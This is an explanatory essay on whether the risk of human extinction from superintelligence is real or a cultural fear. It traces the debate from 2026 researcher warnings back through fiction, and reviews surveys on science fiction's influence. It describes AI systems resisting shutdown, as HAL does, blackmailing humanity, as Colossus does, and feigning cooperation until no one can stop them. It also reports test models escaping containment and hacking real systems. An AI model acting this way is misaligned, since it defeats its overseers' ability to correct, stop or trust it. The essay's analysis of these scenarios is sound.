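# Superintelligence and human extinction: real risk or cultural fear?

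## What exactly is being claimed?

AI researchers had argued for years over whether a superintelligent machine might kill every human being, and in September 2026 the dispute reached the general public. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one yet. Some people who build today's AI systems think one could arrive within years and could end human life. Sceptics think this forecast retells an old story about rebellious machines.

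On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. Coxon wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon considered the safety work at both companies inadequate given the pressure of the race, but did not call it fake. Coxon also objected to private companies making this decision alone.

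Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reprinted the post and noted that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low. The British radio station Gaydio reported that he worries about AI using its own abilities to build a smarter version of itself, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

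The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press story that ran in Fortune as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, counted over 150 million views two days after the resignation, though some people will have looked more than once. Forlini thought this might be the first AI warning to reach the mainstream. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take the warning seriously.

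The posts make slightly different claims, though most readers probably heard a single warning. Coxon's sentence about the end of the decade describes what developers believe, so it could be true even if they are wrong. Hubinger gave his own probability that all humans would die by about 2036. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, described a wider range of outcomes over a shorter period than Hubinger did. He wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and thought it could come in the next few years, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

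Coxon and Hubinger also did not set out the steps by which people would die. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) excerpts a BBC report that makes this point about Hubinger, and Forlini complained that Coxon had offered no proof or specific examples. A vague warning may still be correct, but nobody can check it before deciding what it means.

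### Misalignment and loss of control

Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. It requires neither malice nor consciousness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives an example: developers may train a model to predict the next word in a text when they want a product that gives people accurate and helpful information. These aims only partly overlap, so a chatbot may confidently give a wrong answer. The worry about superintelligence is that the same kind of mismatch would arise in a system too capable for anyone to correct. The danger may not require superintelligence. Maxwell reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in the week of Coxon's resignation that systems need not match humans at everything to become dangerous.

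Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. Official definitions differ on how hard it must be to regain control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition from Bengio's review, which covers only cases where "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), has a looser definition, under which people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this would include a single misbehaving model that engineers switch off the next day, so a headline about "loss of control" could refer to an incident that brief or to one that may be impossible to reverse.

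People can also lose control of AI without a struggle. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates an active form, in which AI systems evade or oppose human oversight, from a passive form, in which people hand over important decisions because their competitors are doing so or because they trust the machine's judgment. Films about AI mostly show the active form. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes the possibility that someone deliberately lets a highly autonomous system loose.

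### Four claims under one word

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all. People in this debate use the word for a range of outcomes, covering at least four different claims.

The most extreme claim is that AI kills every human being. Extinction is a very demanding standard, because a disaster that killed 99% of the world's population would leave some 80 million people alive.

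A separate claim is that AI permanently takes control. People may live on, perhaps in comfort, but they never again decide their own future. Writers on the subject use "existential catastrophe" to mean either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that an irreversible loss of control will not always lead to extinction, and might instead mean anything from a dystopia to the "complete marginalization of humanity". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon's posts, wrote in a post that Axios quotes that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it". In that case, he wrote, "most people could die". He therefore expects the loss of control, but describes the deaths of most people, not all, as a possibility.

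Another claim is that people will use AI to kill on a huge scale, for instance by designing a biological weapon or crippling the infrastructure cities depend on. This could happen even if the AI did exactly what its user wanted, so making AI more obedient would not help, but restricting who can use it might. Forecasters who study such events often ask about a "global catastrophe", which they define as the death of more than 10% of the people alive within five years. That would be over 800 million deaths, which is still far short of extinction.

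The mildest claim is that AI does serious harm from which people can recover. This has already happened. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, within about a week of each other, that models under test had escaped their closed environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Fortune reported that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. In one case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Forlini suspects this hack made the public more willing to listen to Coxon.

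A system that escapes from a test might in principle go on to escape permanently, and a system beyond anyone's control might kill people. But each step needs its own argument. The summer's break-ins are good evidence that an AI system can act against its developers' wishes. They are much weaker evidence that one could defeat every attempt to stop it, and almost no evidence about whether it would then kill everyone.

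### The same number, two meanings

P(doom) usually means a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains. Estimates also differ in the time span they cover and in what they assume. An estimate that assumes somebody builds superintelligence will normally be higher than one that allows for the chance that nobody does.

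Estimates of about 10% can refer to different outcomes. Hubinger's is the chance that all humans die within ten years. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, which rejects the idea that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. It also gives a chance of about 8% that people use AI to bring about extinction or permanent disempowerment by some other route in the near future. Together, these come to a little over 10%.

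Hubinger and the essayist could therefore both say "ten percent" and mean different things. The essayist's total includes futures in which everyone survives but has no power, and most of it comes from something other than misaligned AI. Adding the essayist's two numbers cannot produce a figure like Hubinger's, because neither separates death from disempowerment. The essayist also applies p(doom) only to the 2.6%, so someone who asked for the essayist's p(doom) would hear about a quarter of the total for all the routes combined, though the beliefs behind both numbers would be the same.

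It is unclear how much trust these numbers deserve. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own estimate is between 10% and 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios. But even the low figures are very high by ordinary safety standards. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects to people trading p(doom) numbers at parties as if discussing a science fiction story. It argues that a 5% chance of killing everyone would be more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field.

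### The 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, released the best-known public version of the claim, a single sentence for experts and public figures to sign. The *Statement on AI Risk* reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." It does not estimate how likely extinction is.

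The most newsworthy part of the statement was who signed it. Hinton and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, signed. So did Bill Gates, as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentions that Meta's leaders did not. One of the Center's stated aims was to show people how many others already took the most severe risks seriously.

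To attract so many signatures, the statement had to leave a lot out. It gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, so people who feared an engineered plague and people who feared a rogue superintelligence could both sign it. The signatures show that belief in the danger was not confined to the fringe of the field, contrary to what some critics had supposed, but they don't show how likely the signatories thought extinction was. Hubinger's post three years later was easier to prove wrong because it gave both a probability and a deadline.

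### Why a real risk can also be a cultural fear

Several signatories were running the companies that build the technology, which made their motives easy to question. Axios reported in September 2026 that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them. Others attribute the fear to culture, arguing that people have watched machines rebel in films all their lives and now read the same plot into real events.

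Either diagnosis could correctly explain why people hold their beliefs about AI without showing whether those beliefs are true. Judging a belief true or false by its origin is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream is not evidence for or against the ring, which chemists accept because of how benzene behaves. Similarly, a researcher who first worried about AI after seeing a film at the age of twelve may have found good reasons since.

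The origin of a belief does matter in one respect. A belief is evidence of a danger only if people would be less likely to hold it if the danger did not exist. To use invented numbers, suppose you start out thinking there is a 10% chance that superintelligence would be deadly, and that experts would sound the alarm with a probability of 90% if it were deadly and 30% if it were not. Hearing the alarm should then triple your odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. But if films had shaped the experts so thoroughly that they would sound the alarm with a probability of 90% either way, you should stay at 10%.

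The argument from culture often goes too far by treating the risk as zero. If the fear is purely cultural, the fact that people are afraid is not evidence of danger, but any other evidence counts as much as before. Likewise, if an executive would call a product safe whatever the engineers found, that assurance is not evidence of safety.

Whether superintelligence is a "real risk" and whether it is a "cultural fear" are therefore separate questions, and history has examples of danger and fear occurring both together and separately. Nuclear war was dangerous and frightened people. In 1910 the tail of Halley's Comet frightened people who had heard that its gases would poison the air, but it did no harm. Pandemics were dangerous but "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", as Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, put it in 2023. Many people now fear superintelligence,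 but their fear doesn't establish whether it is dangerous.

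## Where does the story of rebellious machines come from?

People told stories about artificial creatures that escape their makers' control long before computers existed. In the best-known golem legend, Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague makes a man out of clay and brings him to life to protect the city's Jews. Loew lived in the sixteenth century, though storytellers seem to have attached the legend to him only in the nineteenth. The golem bears no grudge, but in some versions it runs amok, and in one comic tale it keeps fetching water until the house floods because nobody told it to stop.

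The flooded house is close to what AI researchers now worry about. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), borrowed the legend for the title of his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.* In 1960 he had warned how hard it would be to make "the purpose put into the machine" match what people actually want. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, lists this among the early warnings from scientists, but credits fiction with recognising the danger first.

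Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) gave the creature a motive. He starts out gentle and turns to murder only after his maker abandons him and everyone he meets drives him away. Shelley also extended the threat from a few deaths to the whole species. Victor Frankenstein agrees to make the creature a mate, then tears her apart because he fears that the pair's descendants might "make the very existence of the species of man a condition precarious". The creature isn't a machine, but many later films about machines also have a reckless maker whose creation has a reason to hate him.

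### Butler's successors

The idea that machines in particular might replace humanity appeared in June 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Samuel Butler, a young Englishman, wrote it under the name "Cellarius". He had read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after reaching the colony in 1859 and, as Taylor and Dorin recount, sent the paper a number of letters about it.

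Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life. He wrote that they had developed from the lever to the great steamships, and that people drove this evolution by keeping the machines that served them best, just as natural selection drives evolution among animals. He then asked what sort of creature would succeed humanity as the ruler of the earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

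Butler imagined machines that felt no jealousy, greed or ambition. People would become to them "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably live more comfortably than before. The machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to build, feed and repair them. Butler saw that this protection might not last, because machines would no longer depend on people if they ever learned to reproduce without help. He ended by demanding that every machine be destroyed, and added that if this had become impossible, people were already slaves.

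Butler's letter therefore describes humans permanently losing control without going extinct. They lose it passively, as more and more people spend their lives tending machines. He expanded the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country where most mechanical inventions have been destroyed. History of Information's *In his Novel "Erewhon" Samuel Butler Describes Artificial Consciousness* explains that they were destroyed in a revolution because people thought them dangerous. Butler was making fun of Victorian society, and partly of Darwin, so it is hard to tell how much of this he believed, but the reasoning in the letter works whether or not he did.

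### From the robot factory to Skynet

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920 and first performed in Prague the following year, is the source of both the word "robot" and the story of robots massacring humans. Čapek's brother Josef suggested the word, according to Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022). It comes from the Czech for forced labour. The play's robots are artificial workers made of flesh rather than metal, and they rise up and kill everyone except one man, who still works with his hands. An online guide to the play, *RUR*, quotes their manifesto, which orders them to exterminate the human race and adds, "Work must not cease!"

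The mechanised slaughter of the First World War appalled Čapek, and he told a London paper that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands", a remark quoted in The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*. The people in his play are doomed before the revolt starts because they have stopped having children. Čapek was also mocking the efficiency experts of his day, who valued workers by their output. In *Enslaved Minds*, Kanta Dihal, a scholar of stories about AI, compares the uprising with the long history of slave revolts, and on that reading the audience may feel that the robots have good reason to rebel.

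Newspapers applied the story of rebellious machines to real computers as soon as those existed. One newspaper warned that humans might become extinct, the "victims of their own brain products", according to Oxford University Press (2018). When a pilot model of a computer designed by Alan Turing went on display, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". This was long before *The Terminator*, so the films that people usually blame today did not cause those journalists' fear.

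Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories around 1940, was tired of stories about robots that destroyed their makers. He gave his own robots Three Laws. A robot may not harm a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm; it must obey orders unless they break the First Law; and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. Asimov also coined the term "Frankenstein complex" for people's ingrained dread that a robot will turn on them. This idea is an early version of the argument that fear of AI is cultural. But in "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the mathematician Peter Bogert accuses the robot psychologist Susan Calvin of having the complex, then concedes that it has some justification and that this is why robots need a First Law.

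In that story, an irritated engineer tells a robot to get lost, and it obeys by hiding among dozens of identical robots. Asimov based most of his plots on sensible rules that produced results nobody had wanted. Dihal, in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, calls the Laws "a storytelling device" and finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report referred to them. In another Asimov story, "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), benevolent machines follow the Laws so thoroughly that they quietly take over the world economy to keep people from harming themselves. Hollywood later used his title *I, Robot* for a film in which, as KQED points out, Will Smith fights a robot rebellion.

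HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), hardly has a body, only red camera lenses and a calm voice. HAL kills most of the crew after learning that two of them plan to disconnect it, and tells the survivor that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. HAL may fear dying, as it later says, but it also has a practical reason to resist, because it can't complete the mission if someone switches it off.

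*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) extended the danger from one spaceship to the whole world. The United States gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles so that no human can launch them by mistake. The computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and uses the missiles to blackmail humanity into obedience. It promises to end war and famine, and it is still in control when the film ends.

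James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) begins with a similar defence network, Skynet, but Skynet tries to kill everyone. It starts a nuclear war, then hunts the survivors with machines, including one that looks human until its skin burns away. The humans have a resistance movement and a good chance of winning. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines won long ago and use people as a source of power, which makes little physical sense because a human body needs more energy in food than it gives back. The film's new idea was that people could lose everything without noticing, because the machines keep them in a simulated world that most take for real.

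### The hopes behind the fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Cave and Dihal examined 300 fictional and nonfictional works about AI and found four hopes, each paired with a fear. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal explain these pairs and describe the works they came from as Anglophone and Western.

| Hope | The fear that comes with it |
|---|---|
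| Immortality: AI keeps us alive and healthy | Inhumanity: we become more machine than human |
| Ease: AI frees us from work | Obsolescence: nobody needs us |
| Gratification: AI gives us what we enjoy | Alienation: we prefer machines to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives us power over others | Uprising: that power turns on us |

Each hope in the table depends on people keeping control of the machines, and the matching fear sets in as they lose it. This explains why so many of the rebellious computers on film begin as weapons. In *Colossus*, the generals want an unbeatable defence and get one that even they can't overrule. *R.U.R.* combines two of the pairs, since its robots first make human work unnecessary and then make war on humans.

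The uprising is also only one of eight recurring themes in Cave and Dihal's classification, and half of them are hopeful. If stories distort people's judgement of AI, they could make people too hopeful as well as too fearful. Someone who learned from fiction to expect a cure for death may be as badly misled as someone who learned to expect Skynet. The classification doesn't establish which stories people remember or whether the stories change anyone's mind. Researchers have to measure those separately.

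### How fiction and research influenced each other

The clearest borrowing is by Alan Turing, who laid the foundations of computer science. In his 1951 lecture "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he supposed that people could build thinking machines. He reasoned that the machines would soon outstrip us, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as Butler described in *Erewhon*. Turing's mother recalled that he was especially fond of the novel, and she thought it had "possibly set him to think about the construction of an actual intelligent machine".

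Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant the lecture. Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of Turing's papers, called its vision of the future "comic-strip stuff". Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has written widely on Turing, thought he was gently mocking people who panic about machines, but with a serious edge. In a BBC talk the same year, Turing called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. He may well have been teasing his listeners while believing what he told them.

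I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, then proposed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine cleverer than any human would set off recursive self-improvement. This idea later became central to the argument that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Good knew that it already appeared in fiction. He wrote that it was "worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction" (quoted in Barrat, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*), and remarked in the same 1965 paper that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

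Kubrick then consulted Good for *2001*, according to The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*. Accounts differ on when this happened. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) says Good went to Hollywood in 1967, while a blog by the Virginia Tech library places the work before he moved to the United States that year. The library's version is more likely, because Kubrick shot the film at studios near London. Nobody seems to have recorded what Good told Kubrick, so the idea that HAL owes much to Good is a guess. Arthur C. Clarke did use the names of Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in his novel of *2001* to explain how HAL could think, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*.

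Good became more pessimistic with age. He opened his 1965 paper by declaring that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. In a biographical note from 1998, which Barrat found among Good's papers, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". His reason was that international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by machines, and he did not mention HAL.

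Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote prize-winning science fiction. In his list of publications, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he describes a 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Singularity was his name for the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to predict. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) made the term famous. He delivered that essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium, and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

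Vinge thought science fiction writers might have been the first to feel the problem, because their job was to work out what technology would do and they kept arriving at a future they could no longer imagine. He quoted Good's paper, and he also considered and rejected an idea from fiction, arguing that rules like Asimov's would make a machine less capable if they were strict enough to be safe, so competition would favour machines without them. He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), he matched scenarios for the future of computing with novels, including his own *A Deepness in the Sky*.

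The extinction warning is older than Vinge's fame can make it seem. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), a sceptical essay by a mathematician, calls Vinge's 1983 column the warning's true origin. But Čapek had staged human extinction more than sixty years earlier, and newspapers had predicted it when computers were new. The lines that Klainerman quotes from the column describe a world that "will pass far beyond our understanding", which does not necessarily mean human extinction.

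Turing had read Butler, Good had read science fiction, and Vinge wrote it, so these researchers' shared warning is weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached it independently. But Butler had used Darwin's biology to argue that machines improve much faster than animals evolve and may overtake us, and Turing took up that argument. Readers can check it on its merits, even though it first appeared as a joke in a colonial newspaper.

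### The film plot and the researchers' scenario

The modern technical scenario is much less dramatic than the films. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, state its starkest version as a hypothesis: almost any goal we could give an AI would end in everyone's death if the system pursued it far enough. They call it Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the rule that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. They don't take a position on whether it is true. The hypothesis and the wider worry about misaligned superintelligence differ from the typical film on five points.

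| | Typical film | Researchers' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Hatred, revenge, fear or ambition | Indifference: people are in the way of some other goal |
| Body | Robots, often shaped like people | Software that acts through networks, equipment and people |
| Consciousness | The machine wakes up | Makes no difference |
| Visibility of the conflict | Open war | Perhaps nothing to see until it is too late |
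| Can humans win? | Yes, narrowly | Probably not, once the system is far more capable than they are |

The clearest difference between the machines in films and the AI that more careful writers describe is motive. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) contrasts Skynet, which sends robots to gun down crowds, with an AI that is indifferent to people. A film needs a villain whose reasons the audience can grasp. Indifference is hard to act, and a hero can't argue with a machine that wipes out humanity as a side effect of some dull industrial task.

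Films usually give AI a body for a similar reason, since a data centre offers little to show on screen. HAL and Colossus are exceptions. Cave and colleagues suspect that the habit of showing AI with a body leads people to worry about "gun-toting killer robots" and to overlook problems such as biased algorithms. The extinction scenario that researchers describe still requires some physical way to kill people, but this could be a laboratory that fills an order or a person who takes a bribe.

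On screen, a machine usually becomes a character when it becomes conscious. In Philip K. Dick's novel *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960), a supercomputer threatens humanity because it is "in essence alive". *AI panopticon surveillance and dystopian worldmaking in Philip K. Dick's Vulcan's Hammer* treats this theme as central to the book. The technical argument for extinction risk requires only a system that is good at choosing actions that achieve its goal, whether or not it is conscious. A chess program, for example, beats its opponent without wanting anything in the way a person does.

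The last two differences arise because an audience needs a fight to watch and must not know who will win. Skynet attacks openly and fails to kill its target. A superintelligence that expected resistance would have good reason to cooperate until nobody could stop it. Vinge imagined a mind locked in a house by masters who think much more slowly than it does. Over the years, it offers them "helpful advice" that also sets it free. He thought this showed that confinement could not work. Some stories break the pattern. Colossus wins, and most people in *The Matrix* don't know there is a war. The robots also win in *R.U.R.*, but the play softens its ending by letting two of them fall in love, so that something like humanity can begin again.

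If researchers had simply absorbed their scenario from films, it would probably share more of these details, but it mainly shares the outcome. This is only fairly weak evidence that they aren't retelling *The Terminator*, because they know the film too and have good reason to remove the parts critics would laugh at. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) raises a subtler objection, arguing that tales of AI developing a will to survive, seizing resources and manipulating people reveal more about us than about language models. On this view, researchers have removed the villain's hatred but kept his ambition. Researchers reply that a system wouldn't need a survival instinct to try to stay in operation, because doing so helps with almost any goal, much as it did with HAL's mission.

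The strength of that reply depends on reasoning that films don't have to supply. A scriptwriter can have Skynet become self-aware and launch the missiles within a minute, and the audience will accept both as the premise. Researchers have to explain why a capable system would develop a goal that conflicts with human survival, and how it would get past everyone trying to stop it.

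## Does science fiction make people afraid of AI?

Researchers have tested the claim that films make people afraid of superintelligence, mostly with surveys and interviews. They have found weaker effects than the fame of *The Terminator* might suggest.

### The "killer robots" experiment

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied the dispute over whether to ban autonomous weapons, which can attack people without a human making the decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots" to attract attention. Their opponents reply that the name exploits a fear people picked up from Hollywood. Hardly anyone had tested whether references to science fiction sway the public, though both sides assumed they do.

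Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the study on the political science site Good Authority. They asked respondents which hit films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half the respondents got the film questions first, so that they would have science fiction in mind when they judged the weapons. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed the answers.

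Neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had already found in an earlier survey that the name made no difference, and concluded that campaigners were channelling public concern rather than creating it. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition.

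This experiment measured the effect of a reminder within a few minutes. It couldn't detect a fear that nearly everyone had picked up from films years earlier, because both groups would already have had it. The link between heavy viewing and opposition is also only a correlation, since Young and Carpenter didn't control who grew up watching robot films. When they asked people to explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction and most gave moral or tactical objections, though people don't always know where their objections come from.

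A stronger test is to give people a story and measure what changes. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction in general, not on AI. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but there was no sign that they reduced trust in politics, the effect critics of the genre usually expect. So fiction can change attitudes, at least briefly, but it is hard to predict which ones.

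### Do people who watch more science fiction fear AI more?

A March 2020 University of Delaware survey of about 1,900 American adults seems to contradict the idea that films make people afraid of AI. The university's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020) reports that 67% of people who often watched science fiction wanted more development of AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch it. The frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society.

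But people who watch a lot of science fiction may differ from others in ways that also affect their view of AI. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the same survey and found no significant link between science fiction viewing and support for AI after allowing for gender, education, income, politics, trust in scientists and several other differences. The 12-point gap therefore doesn't show that films make people like AI, and for the same reason the fans' answers in Young and Carpenter's survey don't show that films make people fear it.

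Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,205 of the same people again about six months later. How much science fiction people had watched did not predict whether their attitudes changed, but how closely they followed technology news did. People who followed it almost every day became more favourable to AI than people who rarely did, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. News coverage at the time was fairly upbeat, with 55% presenting AI as progress and 33% presenting it as something that might get out of control. Surveying the same people twice is better than surveying them once because it shows whether the habit or the change of mind came first, but some other trait could still explain both.

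Films may matter more in combination with other influences. In the same study, people who both watched science fiction and followed technology news tended to become more favourable, while those who watched it and often talked about technology tended to become less so. These effects were small, and adding all the combinations to the analysis explained less than 1% more of the variation in people's attitudes.

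The survey also asked people what first came to mind about AI. About 11% of the 1,936 respondents mentioned science fiction, but only 35 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Those who mentioned science fiction were no more opposed to AI than anyone else, and frequent viewers were no more likely to mention a danger. It seems that a film can be the first example of AI someone thinks of without determining their opinion of it.

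In spring 2020, Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 people in the United States about films and AI (*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, 2022). About 19% ticked "take over the world" in a list of things AI can do, while 51% ticked "replace human jobs". People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe in a takeover.

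Whether people found the films realistic did seem to matter. Nader and colleagues report that those who did were 1.3 times as likely to think AI could take over the world. The paper's counts come to about 24% of the 455 people who found the films realistic and 19% of the 175 who didn't. With groups of that size, the gap could easily be chance. Even if the link is real, it could run the other way, because someone who already expects a takeover will find *The Terminator* more believable. The people who found the films realistic were also much more optimistic about AI's future.

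Before the survey, Nader and colleagues showed film clips to small groups of students and staff at the University of Texas and asked what they thought of them. Participants worried more about bias, privacy and surveillance than about doomsday. One did think a catastrophe was realistic, but imagined an AI that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another destroying the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. The participant offered this as a correction to the films, and it is close to the scenario that worries researchers.

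Some popular fears of AI seem to come from films. In an Ipsos survey of 1,008 Poles in May 2023, the most common concern was that AI could take human form (48%), followed closely by the concern that it could become independent of humans (47%). SWPS University published these figures with a study of AI in popular culture. Film-makers care a great deal about human form, which hardly matters to the technical argument about AI risk. The survey did not compare people who watch films about AI with people who don't, so it is only suggestive evidence that films cause these fears.

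### Imagining a future and expecting it

Surveys like these mostly ask whether films change what people believe about AI, but Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, asked whether films change what people can imagine. They distinguish imagination, the futures someone can picture, from expectation, the futures someone thinks likely. For example, you can picture a war with robots in detail and still be confident it will never happen.

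Researchers interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or engineering or worked in IT. Thirty interviews took place between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and thirty between October 2024 and February 2025. They asked each student to imagine two futures with AI and robots, one very bad and one very good, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student really expected.

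The students interviewed could easily imagine bad futures, which they drew from films. One described a world in flames, with people running from robots and fighting a civil war against them, and said this was probably from a film whose title he didn't know. Another answered, "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used a film title as shorthand in this way, expecting the interviewer to know what they meant.

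The students' descriptions of good futures were usually short and vague. One student said that healthcare and education "would be much better" and that every country would be safer. Others pictured a world much like the present, with robots that washed the dishes or a house that obeyed spoken commands. Hardly anyone could name a film that showed an attractive future. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about, and one explained that a world where everybody is happy offers less drama.

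Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". In their view, films give people ready-made plots for disaster and almost none for success. The influence extended beyond fans of the genre. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Only 15 of the 60 students said they liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without prompting. Of the eight who said it had not influenced them, seven still referred to it.

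Yet the students did not treat the films as predictions. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most of the others believed that the films exaggerated a real problem. They thought the worst scenarios unlikely and tended to place them 100 or 200 years away. They usually expected something milder, such as robots helping around the house.

A few students found the films so relentlessly negative that they became more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. They also point out that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film plot. Science fiction could therefore make the public less worried about superintelligence than the evidence warrants, and a survey designed only to detect increased fear would miss this.

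The second group of students relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by machines. Some thought their experience with real AI showed that films exaggerate, while others wondered what would come next if a chatbot could already talk so fluently.

Interviews like these are good at showing how people use films when they think aloud, but they are much weaker evidence of causes, since a student who says films influenced her is only giving her own report. The two groups also contained different people, so some of the difference between them may have nothing to do with ChatGPT. Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that 60 students in one city can't represent the public.

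The gap may also exist because people find it easier to describe disasters than happiness on any subject, with or without films. The researchers didn't ask the same students about a technology that Hollywood has ignored, which would have helped to separate this explanation from their own. The interviews do show that being able to describe a robot war in detail is not a sign that someone expects one.

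### A president watches *WarGames*

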